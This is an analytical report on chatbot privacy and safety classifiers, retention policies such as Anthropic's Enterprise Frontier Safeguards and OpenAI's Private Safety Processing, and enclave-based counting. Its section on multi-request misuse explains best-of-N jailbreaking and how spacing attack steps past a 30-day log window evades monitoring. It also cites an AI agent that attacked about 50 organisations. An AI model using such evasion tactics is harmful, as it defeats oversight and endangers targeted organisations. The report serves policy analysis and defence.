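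Even a bare label or score can matter, because it is meant to convey something about a conversation. Classifier scores are therefore an easier case for contextual integrity than the GPS coordinates Nissenbaum (2019) discusses in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*. Those coordinates appear to have no meaning and so could escape the theory's norms altogether. Scores can also be kept longer than the conversation itself. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), mentions a case in which flagged content may be kept for two years and the classifier's scores for seven.

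Medicine also supplies a good counterexample. Doctors must report measles cases, usually with the patient's name, to the health authorities, who publish the totals. Few patients consider this a betrayal. Counting can be part of the norms of even a very confidential setting, and Nissenbaum's theory allows for new practices that serve a setting's purposes better than the old ones.

Nobody has settled the norms for chatbots. People use the same text box as a search engine, a colleague and a therapist. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, observes that providers reserve broad rights in fine print that most users will never read. If the fine print sets the norms, the provider can authorise itself to do nearly anything. But if users' impressions set them, much ordinary safety work violates them, since a chat can feel private. Because it did, participants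 in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) often told chatbots things they would not tell another person.

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users to judge 30 short scenarios each, in which someone received the user's conversations for some purpose and seven details varied at random. Users found the sharing more acceptable if they had given informed consent, if the conversations were anonymous, and if identifying details had been removed. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital, a government agency or a big technology company. The purpose made no detectable difference either, although it ranged from personalised advertising to fighting terrorism and studying the risks of AI to society.

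These results are awkward for both sides. Under contextual integrity, recipient and purpose should matter a lot. Advocates of telemetry would hope that users make allowances for safety research, but these users made none. Anonymity did make users more accepting, though, and aggregation offers anonymity. The scenarios also involved sharing conversations with someone else, so they don't show how users feel about classification inside the company.

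Consent turned out to be important, but it is hard to get for content inspection. A provider can tell users plainly that it classifies their chats for safety, but it can't let them opt out, because people planning an attack would be the first to do so.

### Power that nobody has used yet

A second argument comes from republicanism, the tradition in political philosophy whose best-known modern defender is Philip Pettit. Its standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes, yet the slave is not free, because the master could change his mind and would answer to nobody. Republicans call this domination. A provider that can read every conversation and has never misused one still leaves its users dependent on its goodwill.

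*Engagement-Optimized Care* partly supports this view. How well its participants could protect themselves depended on the options companies gave them, however much they knew or worried about the technology. Companies also keep fuller and longer-lasting records of the conversations than users can see, and they owe users few of the duties a clinician would.

As an objection to counting, though, the argument is too broad, because the provider has the plaintext anyway and users would be just as dependent on it with the classifier switched off. Counting does make the conversations easier to use against people, since a table of accounts and labels is much easier to use than a billion unsorted conversations. But models can now read conversations at such low cost that the provider can produce such a table whenever it likes.

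A republican would mostly ask for checks that the provider can't waive, such as outside audits, penalties for misuse and a public list of what the classifiers look for. Published totals might even help a little by revealing which categories the provider counts. So the argument supports regulating inspection more than ending it.

### Whether people hold back

If people avoid lawful subjects because they think someone is watching, inspection does harm even when nobody misuses the results. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. The best-known evidence comes from Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when newspapers began reporting Edward Snowden's leaks about internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined 48 English articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and nuclear enrichment, chosen from the "terrorism" section of a keyword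 list that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Average monthly views fell 19%, from 2,775,709 to 2,249,095.

A simple average can't separate a sudden drop from a trend, so Penney also fitted this model to the 32 months from January 2012 to August 2014:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 P_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the total number of views in month $t$, $D_t$ switches from 0 to 1 in June 2013, $P_t$ counts the months since then, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random variation. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures the sudden drop and $\beta_3$ the change in trend. Penney left out the article on Hamas because two wars in Gaza had sharply increased its traffic. The other 47 articles lost 693,617 monthly views at once, about 24%, and growth of 41,421 views a month turned into a decline of 26,092 a month.

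The drop is less impressive than it looks. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell about 15% at the same time, so Penney attributes only roughly ten percentage points to something other than general traffic. Penney also compared the 30 most privacy-sensitive articles with 23 articles on domestic security, which readers had less reason to avoid. In the basic model, views of the sensitive articles fell by 25%, but the coefficients for the comparison group imply a drop of about 20%. The comparison group's drop shrank to 7% and lost statistical significance only after Penney corrected for autocorrelation, the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the last.

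The change in trend is stronger evidence, because the comparison group had no significant change, but it might have another cause. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably drew readers to articles about terrorism just before the cut-off, which would exaggerate both the earlier growth and the later decline. Penney acknowledges that a true control group was impossible and that readers may have found the same information elsewhere. Other studies of the same months found smaller or briefer effects. By Penney's account, Marthews and Tucker found a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms, and Preibusch found that changes in behaviour faded quickly.

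*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that avoids the problem of coincidental events. The sample was 827 Swiss internet users who answered at least 12 of 19 prompts over six weeks. At each prompt, participants were randomly assigned to see or not see an account of how companies or governments collect data about people. Participants felt less comfortable searching for information, giving opinions and disclosing personal details when they had more exposure to such accounts than usual. But people with more exposure overall were not reliably less comfortable. This looks like the effect of a reminder, and the experiment measured comfort, which may or may not change what people type.

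Evidence on chatbots is thinner. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises answers from 277 chatbot users in a survey by Zufferey and colleagues. Those who ran a model on their own computer reported sharing most categories of information more often, as one would expect if provider access inhibits people. But they may have installed a local model because they had more to share. Ordinary users hold back surprisingly little. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive and most doubted that they would stay private, yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances.

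DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots* reports that a third of users tell chatbots things they keep from other people. CyberInsider gives the sample as 1,944 American adults in June 2026, and notes that DuckDuckGo sells access to a more private chatbot. The company also found that people knew little about what providers do with their chats, so their candour now doesn't show that they would stay candid if they knew more. Tech Policy Press' *The Risks of the Observer Effect from Being Watched by AI* predicts that they would not, and that people who feel watched could give up honest self-expression altogether, but this goes well beyond the evidence.

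None of these studies tested reactions to a provider's safety classifier. If the Swiss result carries over, a widely reported monthly total of flagged chats would remind people that their chats are inspected. That could make them more guarded than the same classifier running without publicity, though the republican would still want the total published.

### From one category to many

To extend hash matching, a provider has to catalogue more files, but adding a category to a language model classifier may take only one sentence of instructions. Critics fear that a system built to count requests about pathogens will later be used to count requests about drugs, protests or leaks to journalists.

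The Homeland Security list that Penney used shows how broad such lists can be. It covers health and infrastructure as well as terrorism, and its keywords include "plot", "agent" and "Red Cross". Commercial uses can multiply too. According to IAPP, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, with personalisation on by default. But neither case shows a safety system spreading to other uses. The list was just broad, and a company that holds the plaintext can personalise advertisements without counting dangerous requests.

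This argument supports a different conclusion from the others, because if the danger is that the provider will add more categories later, then classifying chats for the first one has not yet hurt anybody. A public register of categories, with the date the provider added each one, would address much of the concern. The argument is stronger against scanning on people's own phones, because there the scanner gives the company access it did not have before.

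### Posner's defence of the machine

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, put the opposing case in *The Washington Post* in December 2005, days after the press revealed that the NSA had been intercepting communications without warrants. He argued that a machine's collection and processing of data can't invade privacy, because "a computer is not a sentient being". Computers searched the data for names, addresses and phone numbers that might matter, which kept intelligence officers from reading most of it.

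There are good reasons to think that inspection by a program does little harm to privacy. Most of what people fear from exposure requires a person who can think less of them, gossip about them or blackmail them. Spam filters examine everyone's email, and hardly anyone feels spied on. If somebody has to find a few dangerous messages among a billion, automated sifting also means that people read far fewer of them. If a program examines a conversation about a divorce and flags nothing, it is hard to name anything the user has lost.

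*Automation and the Fourth Amendment* (Tokson, 2011) starts from an idea similar to Posner's but reaches a different conclusion. Under the "third-party doctrine" in American law, people who voluntarily disclose information to someone else lose their constitutional protection against a government search of it. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to dialled phone numbers, treating the phone company's switching equipment as the modern counterpart of a human operator. Tokson rejects that comparison and argues that people should keep their protection for emails and search terms that pass only through automated systems, because no person has received them. If Posner is right that machines don't invade privacy, then people don't give up privacy by giving their words to a machine. Privacy then depends on whether a person opens the conversation, and a classifier's flags help determine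 whose conversations are opened.

Another reply, based on consequences, comes from Ryan Calo's 2011 article on privacy harm. The article distinguishes the unwelcome feeling of being observed from the use of information against someone, and argues that the second does not require a human observer. For example, a program that puts a traveller on a no-fly list harms that traveller even if no official ever sees the data.

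### When the machine can summarise, judge and act

The computers that Posner described matched names and numbers, and an officer then saw either the original message or nothing. A language model can also write a summary, such as "User is hiding a pregnancy from her parents and asks about travel to another state." An employee who reads that sentence learns what the user discussed without opening the conversation. By Posner's own standard, a person has then looked, so it is incomplete for the provider to say that nobody read the chat.

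Models are also used to judge what users intend. The label "malicious" on a question about toxins is a guess about what the user had in mind, whereas anyone can check a program's finding that a message contains a phone number. Providers let software act on such guesses, so the kind of harm Calo describes can happen in seconds with no person involved, whether or not the model has experiences.

Posner's argument holds up best for a design in which a model reads a conversation, adds 0 or 1 to a counter and keeps nothing else. No employee learns anything, and nothing happens to the user. Someone who accepts contextual integrity could still object to the change of purpose, but the harm would be slight. However, the count would not be reliable for rare dangers.

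### A million flags

Suppose users have 1 billion conversations in a month, of which 1,000 are dangerous. If the classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it produces 990 true flags and 999,999 false ones. Fewer than one flag in a thousand is real, and the total number of flags is about a thousand times the number of dangerous conversations.

The standard correction for false alarms doesn't rescue the figure, because here an error of one in a million in the false-alarm rate is as large as the quantity the provider wants to measure. If $b$ is again the false-alarm rate and $s$ is the standard error that the provider will accept, the number of harmless conversations that someone must judge to measure $b$ is roughly

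$$n \approx \frac{b}{s^2} = \frac{0.001}{(10^{-6})^2} = 10^9$$

That is another billion conversations, and even then the uncertainty would be as large as the answer.

Checking the flags takes far less work, but to find 100 real cases, enough to estimate the total to within about 20%, reviewers would have to read a random sample of about 101,000 flagged conversations. At two minutes each, this would take one person nearly two years of full-time work. Almost all of those conversations would come from people who had done nothing wrong, since novelists, nurses and frightened parents also ask about poisons, and many would be private or embarrassing.

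The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, and 0.1% may be pessimistic for a good model. In the review of contractor chats described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged only 0.0009% of exchanges, and some of those flags came from deliberate safety tests, so the rate of real mistakes was lower still. With the other assumptions unchanged, the burden looks like this:

| False-alarm rate | False flags in 1 billion conversations | Flags to read for each real case |
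|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,011 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 102 |
| 0.0009% | 9,000 | 10 |

The last row would make the problem manageable, though contractors' test chats may be easier to judge than customers' conversations, and a classifier that rarely raises a false alarm will usually miss more real cases. A provider could also have a stronger model recheck the flags from a cheaper one. If it cleared 99% of the false flags in the first row, 10,000 would remain. It would probably clear fewer, because models tend to wrongly flag the same harmless conversations. Better software can reduce the number of flags, but people still have to read some of the flagged conversations to check its accuracy.

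### Who reads them

People already read many chats for another reason. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the replies. The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations.

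*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that reviewers can see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. OpenAI uses Privacy Filter for the redaction, and warns on its page about the tool that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. Leaving out the username therefore does little to protect someone with a rare illness.

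Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models when users opt in, and says it removes account identifiers first. A year earlier, contract workers who reviewed chats with Meta's AI said users shared private information, including their real names (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*). Google's Gemini assistant tells users not to enter anything they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see", and IAPP found no other assistant with such a prominent warning. Google can keep reviewed chats for up to three years after the user deletes them.

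These reviewers mostly judge whether an answer was good, so their number doesn't indicate how many people check safety flags. Checking flags for a statistic could be less intrusive in one way, since the reviewer only has to answer yes or no and never needs the account name. It is more intrusive in other ways. Reviewers who improve a chatbot can skip a conversation that looks too personal, but skipping flagged ones would bias the total. Flag reviewers also need expertise, because it is hard to tell a virology student from someone planning an attack, and the provider may have to send the text to outside specialists. If a reviewer finds a real plot, the provider will want to identify the account, as Anthropic does when it runs Clio for safety, and may call the police.

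European law already requires companies to disclose this kind of handover. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company collecting people's data must tell them at that point who will receive it, even if the recipient could not identify them. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats, the company answered only after publication, pointing to a help page.

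## Retained logs and customer-held storage for frontier models

Reviewers can read a conversation only if somebody has kept a copy. Businesses with sensitive data often have zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, which forbid the provider from keeping one. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering ZDR on its most capable models so that it could look for misuse that is visible only across many requests. Customers objected, OpenAI offered them an alternative, and Anthropic changed its design. The dispute was over how much a provider must keep to detect dangerous use, and any count of dangerous use depends on the same records.

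### Classifying, storing and reading

Besides answering a prompt, a provider can classify it as it passes through, store it, or let a person read it, and can do any one of these with little or none of the others. OpenAI's moderation service only classifies text for developers, and OpenAI's table of retention periods lists no storage for it. Anthropic kept the contractor chats described earlier for months without classifying them. Stored logs can also expire without anyone opening them.

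Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider doesn't store customer content, so its staff can read almost none of it, but the provider still classifies it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety systems for ZDR customers evaluate each interaction individually and already send the company a signal about the type of activity they find. Anthropic's help page *Covered Models* says that where the company allows ZDR on its newest models, its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic.

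By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These contain prompts, responses and "metadata derived from that customer content, such as classifier outputs". Zero data retention (ZDR) removes "customer content" from the logs. Read literally, that wording lets OpenAI keep a record that a request looked like a cyberattack after the request itself is gone. ZDR also has smaller gaps. Uploaded files, fine-tuning jobs and batch processing are not eligible, and OpenAI may keep, for up to 24 hours, encrypted numbers that the model computed from a prompt, to answer similar requests faster.

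A provider could therefore today publish the total number of flags from its zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers. It would struggle to check that total afterward, because the flagged conversations would have been deleted. A second model could recheck each flagged request before deletion, but nobody could later check the second model's decisions either.

### Misuse that takes many requests

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of what a system misses if it looks at requests one at a time. The attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets past the safeguards. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of working, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts works is

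$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If the chance $p$ that a single attempt succeeds is only 0.5%, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A provider whose system deletes each request immediately cannot distinguish 500 attempts by one account from one attempt each by 500 curious people.

Other attacks come in pieces that look different from one another. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and later asks about remote access or about what security tools can detect. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that each of three such questions is 20 times as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. The odds that an account which asks all three belongs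 to an attacker are then

$$\frac{1}{99{,}999}\times 20\times 20\times 20\approx 0.08$$

That is about one chance in 13, compared with one in 5,000 after a single question. The multiplication treats the questions as independent among innocent users, but those who ask one are more likely to ask the others. A professional security tester who asks the first will quite likely ask all three, so the real odds would be much lower. Looking across conversations helps a lot, but it still produces many false alarms, mostly about people who work in security.

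Real cases give the argument some support. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent attacked roughly 50 organisations, delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Some attackers also take over the accounts of legitimate businesses. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* points out that these takeovers are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

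Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some record of it. But that doesn't mean it must keep the full text. A running tally of blocked requests for each account would expose most best-of-N attacks, and so would fingerprints of recent prompts, which would reveal hundreds of near-copies.

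The full text is much more useful against a slow campaign. An ordinary question about remote access doesn't warrant a label worth keeping, and it becomes suspicious only after a later question. If the provider has kept the text, it can also run a better classifier over it after learning of a new technique. Espionage is therefore a better example for Anthropic than best-of-N.

Stored requests can be stolen or obtained by court order, and a company that sends 200,000 requests a day under a 30-day retention rule always has 6 million of them in storage. An attacker can still keep any two steps of an attack from being in the logs at the same time by spacing them more than 30 days apart.

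### The 30-day rule

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept every prompt to its Covered Models, and every answer, for at least 30 days. It then deletes them automatically unless a safety investigation or the law requires longer. Anthropic defines Covered Models as those whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier models and create a higher risk if misused. The rule took effect with the release of two of them, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, and Fable adds safeguards, mainly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic has since added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of each to the category.

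The rule also applied to customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A business with ZDR could keep it for older Claude models, but had to turn on retention wherever it wanted to use the new ones. Nothing changed for individuals on consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

The June version of Anthropic's policy, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, said that employees could see a conversation only if it was flagged for "potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would use tools that blocked copying and downloading, and a tamper-proof log would record every access. The later version, which also covers Fable 5.1, is looser. It refers to "potential harm", gives a flag as one example of when review can happen, and no longer mentions the block on copying. It keeps the approved reviewers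 and the log, so Anthropic may only have tidied the wording, but the promise to customers is now less specific.

Regulated businesses disliked the rule from the start. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data this way would break privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That probably overstates the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* calls retention by the provider "awkward to sign off" under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records, which seems more accurate.

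Anthropic describes the complaints in more practical terms. A bank that adds another company to hold its data has to notify all its customers and update contracts. Many firms also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and their own staff already have the training and clearance. Anthropic reports that these customers generally understood why it wanted to monitor traffic, though it was describing customers it was trying to keep. Still, the objections it lists are about who holds and reads the text, and hardly at all about software classifying it.

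In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the policy would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also warned that the policy could pose real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span many requests.

### OpenAI's alternative and Anthropic's answer

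OpenAI, the main competitor, did not follow Anthropic. On 19 August, a week after the risk report, it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP). Automated systems would look for patterns across related interactions, while the content stayed on infrastructure the customer controlled, unseen by OpenAI's staff. The Next Web reports that the *Wall Street Journal* saw the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers and that, according to Bloomberg, Microsoft and Databricks were among the first to test PSP.

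On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it designed with more than 100 customers. EFS keeps retained conversations in the customer's own cloud account. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and Anthropic sends the flags to the customer's staff instead of its own.

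Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with ZDR for their own internal business applications. So less than a month after calling storage essential, it went without storage for some of its largest accounts. This was defensible, because these were known companies using the model internally, and Anthropic could withdraw the arrangement if anyone misused it. But stolen business credentials were one of its own reasons for wanting a month of logs. Commercial pressure probably mattered, much as the risk report had predicted.

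The Stack explains that customers under EFS must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. The data now sits in the customer's storage instead of Anthropic's, so CX Today's headline overstates the change in saying that Anthropic dropped the requirement.

Both designs are now past the announcement stage. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, and Pogorelec describes EFS as being in public beta. EFS works through Anthropic's platform, Amazon and Google, with Microsoft's Foundry service still to come. OpenAI had planned to start its rollout in September, and by November its documentation listed "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" among its controls for approved customers, who must set up their own storage and meet further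 technical requirements.

The same documentation describes a second version, Private Retention with PSP, formerly called "Eyes Off". Under this version, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and its staff do not review the logs unless the law requires it.

### Who holds the text, the keys and the classifier

Under EFS, the prompt still goes to the provider first, and a copy then goes to the customer's storage. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. The monitoring software later reads the stored conversations and, when it finds a pattern, writes a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects the case and can look up the conversations in the customer's storage.

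The customer also holds the encryption key, which limits the provider less than it might appear to. OpenAI's existing service for business customers shows how such keys usually work. OpenAI generates a data key $k$ to encrypt the content $x$, and the customer's cloud account holds a master key $K$, which encrypts $k$. Storage then contains only

$$E_k(x) \quad \text{and} \quad E_K(k)$$

To read $x$, software must have the customer's key service unlock $k$. In Anthropic's version, the customer's cloud provider logs every operation Anthropic performs with the key, and the customer can cut off access, as Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains. This protects well against someone secretly copying the archive. But monitoring works only while the customer lets the software use the key, and during that time the software has access to the plaintext.

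Anthropic runs the detection classifier on its own platform. For customers who use Amazon Bedrock or the version that Google manages, Pogorelec reports that the cloud company runs the safeguards and that all the data stays within its environment. Amazon or Google therefore inspects the content instead of Anthropic.

OpenAI did not say in its August announcement whose machines run the analysis. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, suggests where the company is heading. Tetali favours safety checks built on encryption and sealed hardware, with proof of how the system handles the data, so that routine human access is unnecessary. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

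Updates matter because the promise that "OpenAI personnel cannot see the content" applies only to people. Software that OpenAI wrote and can change still inspects all of the content. Gogia considers the architecture entirely feasible and thinks the hard part is verifying it. OpenAI's documentation refers customers to a technical white paper, but a description of the system is weaker evidence than a way to check which program is running.

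The classifier needs plaintext in every design in the table, although sealed hardware could hide that text from the machine's operator.

| | Ordinary ZDR | Anthropic's 30-day rule | EFS | ZDR with PSP | Private Retention with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Nobody, after the answer | Anthropic, or the cloud company | Customer | Customer | OpenAI |
| Who holds the keys | Nothing stored to unlock | Provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | Customer, if it opts in | Customer | Customer, in the August preview |
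| Who runs the classifier | Provider, during the request | Provider | Anthropic, Amazon or Google | OpenAI's automated systems | OpenAI's automated systems |
| Plaintext at the classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the provider's staff receive | Type of activity (OpenAI) | Flags, and flagged conversations | No content; flags go to the customer | Category and severity | Category and severity |
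| Who reviews flagged conversations | Nobody, unless the customer kept a copy | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Customer | Customer | Customer, from its own records |

EFS and PSP differ most clearly in what happens after an alert. Under PSP, OpenAI receives the category and severity and uses them to decide whether to act against the customer, which can then appeal and choose to share the conversation. Under EFS, the customer is in charge of the follow-up, according to Anthropic's announcement. Scott DePasquale, president of a banking industry group whose members helped design EFS, said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that they wanted to settle "what automated review can and cannot see" and when, if ever, a person may look.

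### When people at the provider can still read

OpenAI scans images and files for suspected child sexual abuse material as customers upload them. If the classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for manual review even under zero data retention, because US law requires it to report such material. Anthropic may also have to keep a conversation for longer than 30 days if the law requires it, and OpenAI's ban on human review of its private logs has an exception for legal requirements.

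Under a third exception, OpenAI can, at its discretion, notify a specific customer in writing that a model is no longer available to that customer under ZDR. The customer may then be placed under Private Retention, in which only software examines the logs, or "Safety Retention", which OpenAI reserves for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may store whatever the classifiers flag for that customer, and its staff may read it.

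This is a sensible rule for catching attackers. It also means that humans again read the traffic of the customers who look most dangerous, and a count of biological or cyber misuse would mostly be about those customers. A company that OpenAI has notified by mistake loses as much privacy as a real attacker, at least until it clears its name.

### Individuals and employees

None of this helps people who use a chatbot on their own account. Axios notes that PSP is for eligible business and developer customers, and that OpenAI's ZDR controls do not apply to people on the Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans. OpenAI's European privacy policy lets it monitor any content on its services to prevent misuse. Anthropic routinely keeps consumer conversations.

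Customer-held storage is impractical for individuals because hardly any of them have a cloud storage account with its own encryption keys, or a security team to investigate an alert. A bank can investigate an employee whose activity is flagged, but when the person under suspicion is the only customer, sending them the flag just warns them. Still, a patient who tells a chatbot about a diagnosis from a private account has much weaker protection than a hospital that sends the same diagnosis under a business contract.

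When a company says EFS keeps data under its own control, that control belongs to the employer, not to its employees. An employee might ask Claude about a union, a grievance against a manager or a pregnancy. Their employer can dismiss them, whereas Anthropic's staff can do very little to them.

How much EFS changes depends on what the company did before. Anthropic's *Claude enterprise solutions* lists a Compliance API, which employers can already use to retrieve staff chats, files and activity logs. Many companies monitored their employees' computers long before that. But a company that used ZDR and kept no logs of its own now has to create an archive to get the new protection. It also receives alerts that give its security team a reason to open the archive.

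The alerts are supposed to concern serious misuse, so a question about a union shouldn't trigger one. However, whether the employer may search the archive for complaints about managers depends on the access policy it writes and on employment law. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic and the cloud companies are not allowed to have people review the archive's content or use it to train models, but those limits don't apply to the employer.

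The "customer" can also be a company that builds its own product on the model and sells it to others. Cognition, which sells an automated software engineer built on models such as Claude, said in a statement to Anthropic that it expects its customers' data to stay on Cognition's side. A programmer who uses such a product may work for an employer that has a contract with Cognition, which in turn has one with Anthropic. The programmer is unlikely to know which of them holds the archive.

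### Whether alerts could supply a count

OpenAI receives a category and a severity for each alert, so it could publish monthly totals of each without seeing any prompts. The totals would cover customers whose content its staff can't read, and a sudden jump in severe biology alerts would be worth knowing about. But turning a count of alerts into a count of dangerous uses raises several problems.

An alert about a pattern might cover two conversations or two thousand. A rolling window adds the risk of counting an attack more than once. A one-day attack stays inside a 30-day window for 30 days, so software that checks daily without merging its findings will report it 30 times. Attacks that span several companies are also hard to count. If an attacker uses stolen accounts at three companies, each with its own archive and key, software that cannot compare the archives may produce three alerts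 for one attack, or none, because each company's share looks harmless. Banks would presumably resist a system that pooled their conversations with those of other firms, even if only software read them.

The Stack reports that EFS customers store the data under their own retention policies, so windows may also vary between companies. A customer with a longer window would tend to generate more alerts from the same behaviour.

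Anthropic could count the Safety Cases that its own systems create, but it would need Amazon and Google to report totals where they run the safeguards, and all three companies would have to use the same definitions.

Then somebody has to find out which alerts are right, and in these designs only the customer can look. Suppose that customers receive $N$ alerts in a month, investigate and report on $m$ of them, and confirm $c$. The number of true alerts, $T$, must lie in the range

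$$c \le T \le c+(N-m)$$

With 1,000 alerts, 400 reports and 8 confirmed attacks, the number of alerts that were real attacks, $T$, could be anything from 8 to 608. If the other 600 alerts resembled the first 400, the best estimate would be 20. But companies would choose which alerts to investigate and which results to report, and a company that finds an attacker in its network has good reasons to disclose as little as possible.

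A contract could fix part of this by requiring each customer to mark a random sample of alerts, chosen by the provider, as "real" or "false alarm". The provider would learn only whether each sampled alert was real, and would see no content. The accuracy of the answers would still depend on companies being honest about their own staff, and on security teams being able to recognise dangerous biology, which most have never had to do.

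Missed cases are harder to count, because they produce no alert. Someone would need to examine a random sample of conversations that the software had passed as harmless. Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep a sample of requests along with the flagged ones for automated safety review, at least for one of its newer services. If that sample is random, a stronger model could search it for missed cases, but no person at OpenAI could then confirm what it found. Planted test conversations could also help, but only with known kinds of attack.

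A provider could produce a total it can check much more easily from consumer chats, where it still holds the text and its staff are allowed to read what the classifiers flag. It would then inspect mostly individuals' chats to produce a published figure. The figure would also be least reliable for large businesses, which run many of the agents that per-agent identity is meant to trace.

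## Counting inside sealed hardware or under encryption

In every design that businesses can now choose, the provider's software reads plaintext, and customers have to trust the provider about what the software does next. Engineers at Google, Apple and Meta have been trying to let a user's device check this instead. They run the software on hardware designed to keep even its owner out, and they publish in advance which programs may run there. If those programs release only totals, a provider can in principle count conversations without seeing them.

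Google has built a working version. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) announced it in October 2025, and *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

### How a phone can check a server

On an ordinary server, an administrator can read anything in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that stay on the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

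That would achieve little by itself, since the company could load a program that sends everything to its own staff. The user's phone needs to know which program is running, and it finds out through remote attestation. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a typical exchange. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software, $m = H(\text{software})$, where $H$ is a hash function whose output changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The software creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one inside the enclave and hands out the public one, $pk$. The processor then signs the fingerprint and the public key, along with a random number $r$ that the phone has just supplied:

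$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}(m, pk, r)$$

AMD, which makes the processors in both Meta's and Google's systems, certifies each chip's signing key. A valid signature shows that a genuine AMD chip is running the software with fingerprint $m$, and that only this software can decrypt what the phone encrypts with $pk$. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old signature as a new one.

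A fingerprint doesn't reveal what the software does, though, so the company publishes the fingerprint in a transparency log, a public list from which entries can't be removed unnoticed. Where the company also publishes its source code, as Google does for the analysis system, outsiders can compile the code and check that they get the same fingerprint. Phones send data only to software whose fingerprint is in the log, so the company can't quietly direct one person's phone to a special version.

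The log is useful only if the company keeps it up to date and somebody reads it. According to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026), the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the log for Meta's system in May 2026. It found that 30 had never moved past their starting point and the other 10 had not reached it. This casts doubt on whether outsiders could have checked if Meta was able to read anyone's messages, but it doesn't show that Meta could.

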